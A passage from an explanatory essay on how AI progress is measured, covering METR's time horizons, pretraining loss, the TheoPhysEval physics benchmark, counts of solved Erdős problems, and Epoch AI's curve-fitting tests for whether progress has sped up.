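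METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the newest models were already completing most of the suite. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was therefore imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about ten and a half months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

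In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over those 20 months. That is a little slower than 3.6, but the two horizons were measured on different tasks, which evidently affects the result.

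Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts and uncertain timings. An error as large as the usual spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not test for one bias that would change the slope. If the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, the long tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

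A harder problem is whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to METR's line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

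This may have affected some of the fastest growth on the chart. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the best horizon rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4o to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It doubled every 2.6 months, and most of those doublings were in the easy range. Over the next nine months it rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 3.7 months. These are only three models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the overall growth is exponential, but they give good reason not to read much into a burst of doublings below half an hour.

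METR's own tasks contain very little science. In July 2025, it applied the method to other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond's science questions and on competition mathematics, it found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, much as in software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly.

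The time horizon for science questions is harder to interpret than the one for software. A chemist might take ten minutes to answer a question that a physicist couldn't answer in a day, so the length of the task depends heavily on who you time. The time a person takes on a research task may also include weeks of waiting for an experiment, which don't reflect how hard the task is.

### Pretraining loss

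The loss measures a model before anyone has trained it to solve problems. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if p were always 1, and 0.69 if p were always one half. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

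AI companies had kept these numbers secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers adopt the loss as a common measure. He argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a better predictor of text, so the pace of AI depends on how fast the predictors improve. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for that last model.

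Nobody can tell from those percentages alone what a model will be able to do in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but people matched the earlier abilities to their losses only after the fact. The test data also came from OpenAI's own code, so the measure doesn't track progress in physics or biology separately.

The loss does have real advantages over a benchmark. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. But it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from Anthropic's analysis of OpenAI's models:

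| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher, or about 16 months of frontier progress at 16.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

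AI progress therefore looks very different on a chart of the loss than on a chart of the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ECI did not speed up by nearly as much. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed most of the progress up to 2025 and might have overestimated the change in 2026.

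Ivanov estimated how much progress happens outside pretraining by studying 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. This suggests that pretraining loss doesn't reflect roughly half of the improvement, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

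Comparing losses between companies doesn't work either. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and warned that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even within one company, a change in how text is split into tokens can change the loss, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI made such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some critics suspected that the recent drop in OpenAI's loss came from training more heavily on code. Ivanov's results make that less likely, because losses on code and on ordinary web text rose and fell together in the models he tested.

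Kaplan also worries about using the loss as a legal or voluntary limit. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a lower score on a general index would usually mean a worse product. If companies ever agree to such a limit, the trend in loss before the agreement will be more trustworthy than the values after it.

### How the slope of the success curve changes the apparent speed

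Two measures taken from the same data can also show different rates of progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from a US government list of occupational tasks. Experienced workers rated over 60,000 answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

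The study gives two figures for the same improvement. It reports that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months.

The explanation lies in the equation for the time horizon, logit P = a − b·log2(t). Choose any fixed success rate, call its log-odds c, and solve for the task length:

log2(t) = (a − c)/b

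If a better model raises a by Δa, then log2(t) rises by Δa/b, which means the horizon grows by Δa/b doublings at any success rate. When b is small, success hardly depends on task length, so even a slight improvement lets the model complete much longer tasks at the same success rate.

In the worker study, b is very small. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by only 0.27, or 0.08 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data from March 2025 and found a slope four times as steep, with a fall of 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling. The table combines these slopes with the two doubling times. It uses METR's doubling time for 2024 onwards because that covers about the same period as the other one.

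| | Worker study | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of task length (b) | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Implied rise in log-odds per year | 0.36 | 1.3 |
| Where a 60% success rate stands a year later | 68% | 85% |

The doubling times are nearly equal, but in log-odds the models improved almost four times as fast on the software tasks. The METR column is rough because its slope and doubling time come from different versions of the data, though that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The worker-study column agrees with the published results. At 0.36 log-odds a year, the success rate rises from 60% to 70% over the study's 15 months, and failures fall from 40% to 20% in about 2.7 years.

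The reason the slopes differ so much is less certain. Poor estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the kind of work is a more likely reason. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have one definite solution, while much office work has many acceptable answers. The worker study also put all the necessary information in the prompt and limited answers to 700 words, so its long tasks may have lacked some of what makes real ones hard.

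The doubling time is meaningless in fields where task length barely affects difficulty. For healthcare practitioners, the fall was only 0.06 per tenfold increase in task length, too small to distinguish from zero. If models improved there at the same 0.36 a year, their time horizon would double every 18 days. For legal work, the estimated slope was slightly in the opposite direction, so longer tasks were no harder and the time horizon is undefined.

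Raising the standard for success makes progress look slower on one measure and faster on the other. When only answers better than an average worker's count as successes, failures take longer to halve (3.2 to 4.5 years), but task length doubles sooner (every 1.6 months). Mertens and colleagues describe progress as even faster at the higher standards, but this is true only of the doubling time. Elsewhere they prefer to measure speed by the change in success rate at a fixed task length, which avoids the problem.

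Their data include a group of jobs in the life, physical and social sciences, where models succeeded on 55% of tasks and the log-odds of success fell by 0.24 for each tenfold increase in task length. If the log-odds rose by 0.36 a year, the time horizon for this work would double every 2.4 months, or grow about 32-fold in a year. The share of tasks that models complete acceptably would rise from 55% to about 64% in that year. A laboratory deciding how much routine work to hand over would find the success rate far more useful than the growth in time horizon.

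## Measuring with unpublished and open research problems

Test scores, combined indices and time horizons all depend on a model working out its answers during the test. If a web page in the training text contains a question with its solution, the model may have learned the answer in training, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can distort the rate of improvement as well as the level, because people copy and discuss questions that stay online, giving each later model more chances to learn the answers. An agent, meaning a language model with tools such as web search, can also look the answers up.

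Researchers use unpublished problems and open problems to test models on questions whose solutions they are unlikely to have memorised. Somebody has solved an unpublished problem but kept the solution offline, so an examiner can mark a model's answer against it. An open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have memorised one, but an examiner has nothing to mark its answer against. Nobody can be sure how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it.

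### How physicists built TheoPhysEval

TheoPhysEval, the set of 50 theoretical physics problems on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, began in the spring of 2026, when Suvrat Raju asked a leading model to solve a problem that he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, and 虎嗅网 reports that it succeeded after a few hints. Raju, who was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind, and Praneeth Netrapalli, a researcher there, then asked other physicists for problems. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, quotes Raju as saying that they expected most of the problems to be too hard for the models.

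Each problem in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had to be related to current research, have an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess, and have no solution in print or online. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed something in one of their recent papers so that the published answer gave no clue to the new one. The team calls these "turn-the-crank" problems because the solver extends a known result by known methods. The set contains no important open problems, since the team advised contributors to publish those instead.

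One of the problems is to calculate the Page time of a model black hole, roughly when the information inside starts to come out in the radiation. A published paper does a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. The solver has to recognise the paper from a terse description, rework its equations and solve them on a computer, taking care near the end points, where the equations break down. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day. The team estimates that before modern agents, only a few experts could have solved it, and it would have taken them several days.

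A world expert would typically need about a day per problem, but physicists in neighbouring specialties would take much longer. The topics range from fluid flow and microbial ecology to quantum gravity, and the team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

The team turned symbolic answers into numbers by assigning a value to each quantity. Agents got no hints and had eight hours to solve each problem, or 20 hours for one group of linked problems. Each agent attempted the whole set once with web search and once without.

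| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) | Cost with web search | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 | $14.84 |

Astra cost $2.33 per problem attempted, for work that would take a specialist about a day. GLM 5.3 was the least accurate with web search. It was also the most expensive at list prices, because it used 26 times as many tokens as Astra. The team instead paid $180 for a subscription that covered both of GLM's runs.

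Turning off web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Keeping a problem unpublished therefore hides its answer but not the published methods needed to solve it. The solver still has to adapt those methods to the problem. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used published five-dimensional formulas without changing them to four dimensions, and got the wrong answer.

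The team also can't rule out that some answers leaked, because some contributors used AI tools while solving their own problems.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

News reports give Astra's score as either nearly 90% or 49 out of 50. Raju's own account, which *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes at length, explains both figures. The first marking put Astra in the "late eighties", which on a 50-problem test presumably means 44 correct, or 88%. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, Astra replied that its answers were right and the experts' were wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations, found subtle errors in several and revised their answers, which raised Astra's final score to 49. The "nearly 90%" figure was therefore a provisional score based on a faulty answer key.

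Tabarrok's conclusion that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts goes a little too far, because the experts rechecked the calculations and made the final decision. Still, Astra was right in every disputed case but one. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of the wrong answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and that it returns comments on nearly all of them. 虎嗅网 sensibly cautions that a model asked to find mistakes will always find something.

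No agent solved the remaining problem, which shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The team admits that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

With five wrong answers in the key, even a perfect solver would have scored only 90%, so scores would level off near there and models would seem to have stopped improving. CritPt, the physics benchmark on which progress appeared to slow in 2026, also uses only unpublished problems, as Epoch AI notes, but its answer key still contained errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), the audit of physics benchmarks, reports that most of the supposedly wrong answers the experts reviewed were due to faulty keys, graders or questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of one general test, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a test of condensed-matter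 theory.

On CritPt, the experts kept 54 of the 71 challenges, and Sol solved 94.4% of those in at least one of four attempts. Counting the best of four attempts is more generous than averaging them, and removing 17 challenges changed the test, so this number isn't directly comparable to the 35.7% at the top of CritPt's public table. The other two increases are in averages over four attempts and are too large to dismiss.

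### How much 49 out of 50 can show

If the 50 problems are a random sample of similar ones, Astra's 49 correct answers give a 95% range of about 89.4% to 99.95% for its true success rate. An agent at the bottom of that range would get 49 or more right only about 2.5% of the time, and an agent at the top would get 49 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 correct, which gives a range of about 81% to 98%, overlapping with Astra's. Since both agents tried the same problems, the three on which their results differed are more informative. Astra solved all three, but if the agents were equally good, one of them would win all three by chance a quarter of the time. Opus failed one of the three only because it kept reaching its output limit, and it solved that problem in the run without web search. The test clearly separates both agents from the three weaker ones, but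 it doesn't show that Astra is better than Opus.

These ranges don't account for bias in the choice of problems. The organisers invited experts they knew, and some fields, such as quantum field theory, produce many more hard calculations with checkable answers than others.

The wrong answer in the spring, the score of about 60% in September and the 98% in October don't establish a trend, because they aren't directly comparable. The spring result was for a single question. The September figure came from preliminary results for leading models in general, before the team had finished the full set, and the October figure is for Astra alone. About the last ten points of the October score came from correcting the answers.

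The problems may also have changed. 虎嗅网 reports that the organisers kept making them harder, but Chandra and colleagues say they asked for the hardest problems experts could devise and did not reject any merely because an agent could solve it. If the problems did get harder, the September models would probably have scored lower on the final set, so the raw scores understate the improvement. If the September score relied on uncorrected answers, it was too low, so the raw scores overstate the improvement. We can't tell from the scores alone which effect was larger.

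The level in October is much clearer, but it applies only to calculations that somebody else has already set up. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests whole projects, using 56 tasks drawn from the research of 42 physicists. An agent has to review the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. The best of the 26 setups tested passed 46 of its 168 runs, or 27%. A run must meet every automatic check and every essential requirement set by the experts, so one serious flaw fails it. The reviewers blamed weak reasoning and a lack of expert intuition more than gaps in knowledge. This fits the TheoPhysEval team's experience that agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard.

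Raju told Kagan-Kans there would be no second version of TheoPhysEval, because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. He said you can keep asking about open research, "but that's not an evaluation."

### Counting solved Erdős problems

Mathematicians have tried to evaluate AI with open research problems, most often those posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand of these problems and marks each as open or solved.

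In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that this was a misrepresentation. His site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post. The searches were useful, and Igor Pak told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is "fantastic in finding the right references", but GPT-5 had found no new solutions. A problem listed as open can therefore still be contaminated, because its solution may already be published.

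Later results were new. Chandra and colleagues cite a January 2026 paper on problem 728 that presents a proof the AI system Aristotle wrote in Lean. They also cite a paper from May on the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Two larger efforts reported how many problems they tried. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They resolved 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature, leaving five that seemed new, or 0.7% of the 700. The other effort is FrontierMath Erdős, whose makers fixed the list in advance. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of its 68 conjectures, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. Comparing the 3% with the 0.7% doesn't show how much AI improved,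 because the two lists have different problems and the models had different budgets.

### Epoch AI's open problems and First Proof

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate set of open problems that the group built to track AI's mathematical ability. It notes that by July 2026, results such as the one on unit distances had shown that AI could make highly significant contributions to research without human help. Those results did not show how often AI could do so or how important its contributions usually were, so the group asked mathematicians to help sort the problems into several tiers of significance. The success rate is calculated over every problem on the list, whether or not a model solves it.

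Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes only problems whose proposed solutions a program can check, because marking mathematical papers by hand is slow and even experts make errors. As a result, the first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most such problems.

Epoch AI also asked experts how long people would have to work full time on each problem to have a given chance of solving it. The shortest estimate was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. A ten-year problem would take about 500 times as much work as a one-week problem, but a simple count gives each one point. Epoch AI plans to add problems, so the share solved could fall simply because the list got longer.

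The First Proof challenge, held in February 2026, used ten research-level questions from various areas of mathematics. The mathematicians who set them already had unpublished proofs, so the questions were new to the models but were not open problems. Entrants had a week to get answers from their AI models, and people then judged the proofs. Quanta Magazine reports that the models solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help.

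Ten questions is a very small sample. Six correct answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the success rate. The total also combines the successes of different entrants, which can make the typical system look better than it is. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of solving any given question. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Together they would solve more than six of the ten questions on average, although each system would average only one.

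| Set of problems | Date reported | Solved | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | October 2025 | 10 announced, none new | Not stated |
| Gemini and the Erdős problems | January 2026 | 13, of which 5 seemed new | 700 problems listed as open |
| First Proof | February 2026 | More than half, by all entrants together | 10 questions |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Autumn 2026 | 2, by GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures |
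| TheoPhysEval | October 2026 | 49, by GPT-6 Astra | 50 unpublished problems |

### The denominator problem

If one company solves 20 of the 1,000 open problems it tries, and another solves 20 of 40, both can truthfully announce that AI has solved 20 open problems. But their success rates are 2% and 50%, so if the problems are equally hard, the second company's system is far better.

But the problems may not have been equally hard. The second company might have started with the same 1,000 problems, asked experts which looked easiest, and tried only those 40. If those 40 included all 20 that the first company's system had solved, the same system could have produced both results. A reader therefore needs to know how many problems a company tried, how it chose them, and whether it did so before or after seeing which ones its model could solve.

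This matters for any large total, including the more than 300 open problems that OpenAI said it had settled in October 2026. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", so a large total is easy to produce. He also pointed to a better use of this ability. Mathematicians used to study one problem at a time, but with AI they can try thousands and do statistics on the results. They would need to record the failures too.

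### How a count can grow without better models

If a system tries N problems, makes k independent attempts at each, and has a chance p of success on each attempt, the expected number of problems solved is

N × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Only p depends on how good the model is, and p also depends on how hard the problems are. The table shows one unchanging model as its owner adds problems, then spends more on computing, then chooses easier problems.

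| Change | Problems tried (N) | Attempts at each (k) | Chance per attempt (p) | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| More problems | 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| More computing | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 96 |
| Easier problems | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 183 |

The count rises from 2 to 183 with no improvement in the model.

The formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because a model that fails a problem once is more likely than average to fail it again. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and eight across both. That is a third more than in one run, but the formula predicts about 11.

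A count can also fall while models improve, because models tend to solve the easy problems first. Suppose a list has 100 easy problems, which a model has a 50% chance of solving, and 900 hard ones, which it has a 1% chance of solving. A first pass would solve about 59 problems. A second pass over the rest, with the same chances, would solve only about 34, so the model would have to improve just to keep the count from dropping.

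Tao thinks something like this is happening across mathematics. In a comment that Willison (2026) copied to his blog on 9 September, Tao says that people are mining the supply of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. If they stop, the public lists will become less representative of the problems mathematicians are working on, and we will be able to infer less about research as a whole from a success rate on those lists.

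To measure improvement in the models themselves, researchers would have to run older and newer models on the same problems with the same budget and report every result. TheoPhysEval makes this possible for models that finished training before October 2026, since they can't have learned the problems from its release, but later models may have seen them.

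## Fitting the trend and testing whether it has sped up

A curve that bends upward nearly always fits past scores more closely than a straight line does, because it has more parameters to adjust. A closer fit is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI used a stricter test in its April 2026 study of acceleration.

1. Decide which models count.
2. Choose the curves to compare.
3. Fit each curve to the early scores only.
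4. See how well each curve predicts the later scores, then move the cut-off forward and repeat.

Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write programs to classify data.

### Which models count

Epoch AI prepared the scores in four ways. The first keeps only models that scored higher than every earlier one. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third gives the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records. The fourth also gives a daily value but draws a straight line from one record to the next.

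The last version prevents a change in the release schedule from looking like faster progress. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by one point a month, and it releases one every six months. The best public score is up to date on release day and six points behind just before the next release, so on average it is three points behind. If the company starts releasing every two months, the average gap shrinks to one point. The best public score gains two extra points during the changeover, so a chart of that period shows a speed-up even though the company's research did not get faster. Drawing straight lines between releases removes the problem, because the lines follow the models' steady improvement.

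Frequent releases also distort the scoring of the curves. If ten models come out in one half-year and two in the next, an average over models gives the first half-year five times the weight of the second. Epoch AI therefore calculated the errors by day as well as by model. Its main conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

### Eight candidate curves

In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation. A program calculates the other numbers by fitting the formulas to the data.

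| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | It can change between the two groups, and so can the level |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | It can change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | It rises, but ever more slowly |
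| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is already a logarithm, so even the single line means exponential growth. The exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

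### Scoring the curves on later models

Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI fitted every curve to the scores up to then and measured each curve's error in predicting later scores. It then added one more observation to the window and repeated this. It measured the error for the next model alone and for all models within the next three, six, nine and twelve months. Before looking at the results, it chose six months as the main test because that was long enough to be a real forecast but short enough to test with only a few years of data.

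For a simplified example of one round, take the ECI scores that an earlier Epoch AI analysis lists for models released up to December 2025. Eight of these models set records between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and o1 in December 2024. A single line through all eight rises by 6.9 points a year, while a separate line through the two reasoning models among them, o1-mini and o1, rises by 22 points a year. Three more models set records in the following six months.

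| Model | Actual score | Single line's prediction | Reasoning line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | 144.0 | 138.3 | 149.2 |
| o3, April 2025 | 146.8 | 138.4 | 149.6 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 148.8 | 139.4 | 152.9 |
| Typical error | | 8.0 | 4.2 |

The typical error is the root mean square of the misses, which is the square root of the average squared miss. The single line was much too low and the reasoning line somewhat too high, so the reasoning line had the smaller typical error in this round. But a line fitted to two models is unreliable, and one round with three predictions is weak evidence, so the method uses many rounds.

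Epoch AI then checked whether the ranking depended on any single model. It removed each observation in turn (or, for the daily data, each block covering a tenth of the days) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. With 20 or fewer models, beating the winner in one rerun is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate way to see which curves are close to the best, not as a formal statistical test.

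### Three measures sped up and one did not

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up, compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The difference in level was already visible in December 2024, when o1 scored about 142 on the ECI. The best model without reasoning that month was Gemini 2.0 Flash, with about 135 in Epoch AI's list of record-setters. That seven-point gap is about a third of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-5's scores.

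On each individual measure, several of the upward-bending curves fit about equally well, so Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast the rate is growing. It also can't say which change caused the acceleration, because in the same few months companies began using more computing power for each answer, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning.

A single line, with no change in pace, fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The evidence for a steady pace is weak, though, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, and a modest change in pace would be hard to detect.

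Epoch AI doubts that the speed-up extends far beyond mathematics and programming, because companies have targeted those subjects and answers there are easy to check. The WeirdML result slightly strengthens that doubt, because WeirdML is also a programming test. If progress there really didn't speed up, the gains depend on how closely a task resembles what the models were trained on, even within programming.

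### How far the time horizons depend on the analysis

Epoch AI took METR's time horizons as given, but the horizons also come from fitted curves. In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry tested how much they depend on the details of the fitting. METR had just corrected a mistake, a penalty that made every model's success curve too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Barry then tried other reasonable changes, which affected Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, the most.

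| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, the second row improves the model's record but shortens its horizon. METR's curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct this. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, and the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

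A task can seem unusually long partly because its human time was overestimated. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the figures that METR estimated without timings fall within a factor of four. Barry added artificial errors to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without any errors. He is very unsure of the result and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% in the leading models' horizons.

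Most of these changes shorten the newest horizons more than the old ones, so they flatten the trend. The horizon grew from five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is about 7.2 doublings, or one every 2.9 months. Adjusting the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes gives 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.2 months. That is about 10% slower, far too little to cancel the speed-up since the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported. Other corrections lengthen the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28% to 47%.

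Barry also used cross-validation, hiding one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting how each model would do on it. Giving every model's curve the same steepness produced the best predictions, better than METR's standard method of estimating steepness separately for each model. The separate estimates seem to add more noise than information. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks matters more than these modeling choices. With only about 230 tasks, he says, the horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

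### Jumps and changes of slope

After a jump, scores are higher but keep rising at the old rate. After a change of slope, they rise at a new rate. If a break happens at time t₀, a trend that allows both is

y = a + bt before t₀

y = a + bt + J + d(t − t₀) after t₀

where J is the size of the jump and d is the change in slope. A jump of five points adds five points to every later forecast. A slope that steepens by five points a year adds five points after one year, ten after two and so on.

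A few data points can't always distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of improvement. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year, jump by five points, and then continue rising by 10 points a year. Someone measures them every three months after the jump and fits two lines that have to meet at the break. Because the fit doesn't allow for a jump, the second line has to be steeper to reach the higher scores, so improvement appears to have sped up.

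| Time since the jump | Fitted slope (points per year) | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16.7 | 1.67 times |
| 2 years | 13.5 | 1.35 times |
| 3 years | 12.4 | 1.24 times |

The true speed-up is zero. After one year, the fitted line misses no score by more than 3.3 points. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154, with a confidence interval of about 151.5 to 158.4, so misses of that size could easily be measurement error. If the analyst extends the one-year line for another year without refitting it, it is more than eight points too high by the end, which makes the mistake obvious. Models released long after the break help more in catching the mistake than extra models released soon after it.

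This problem affects Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 record-setters and fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the break between them. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That is an increase by a factor of 1.85, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The bent line scored better than a single straight one on both AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise a curve for each extra adjustable number. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, it scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

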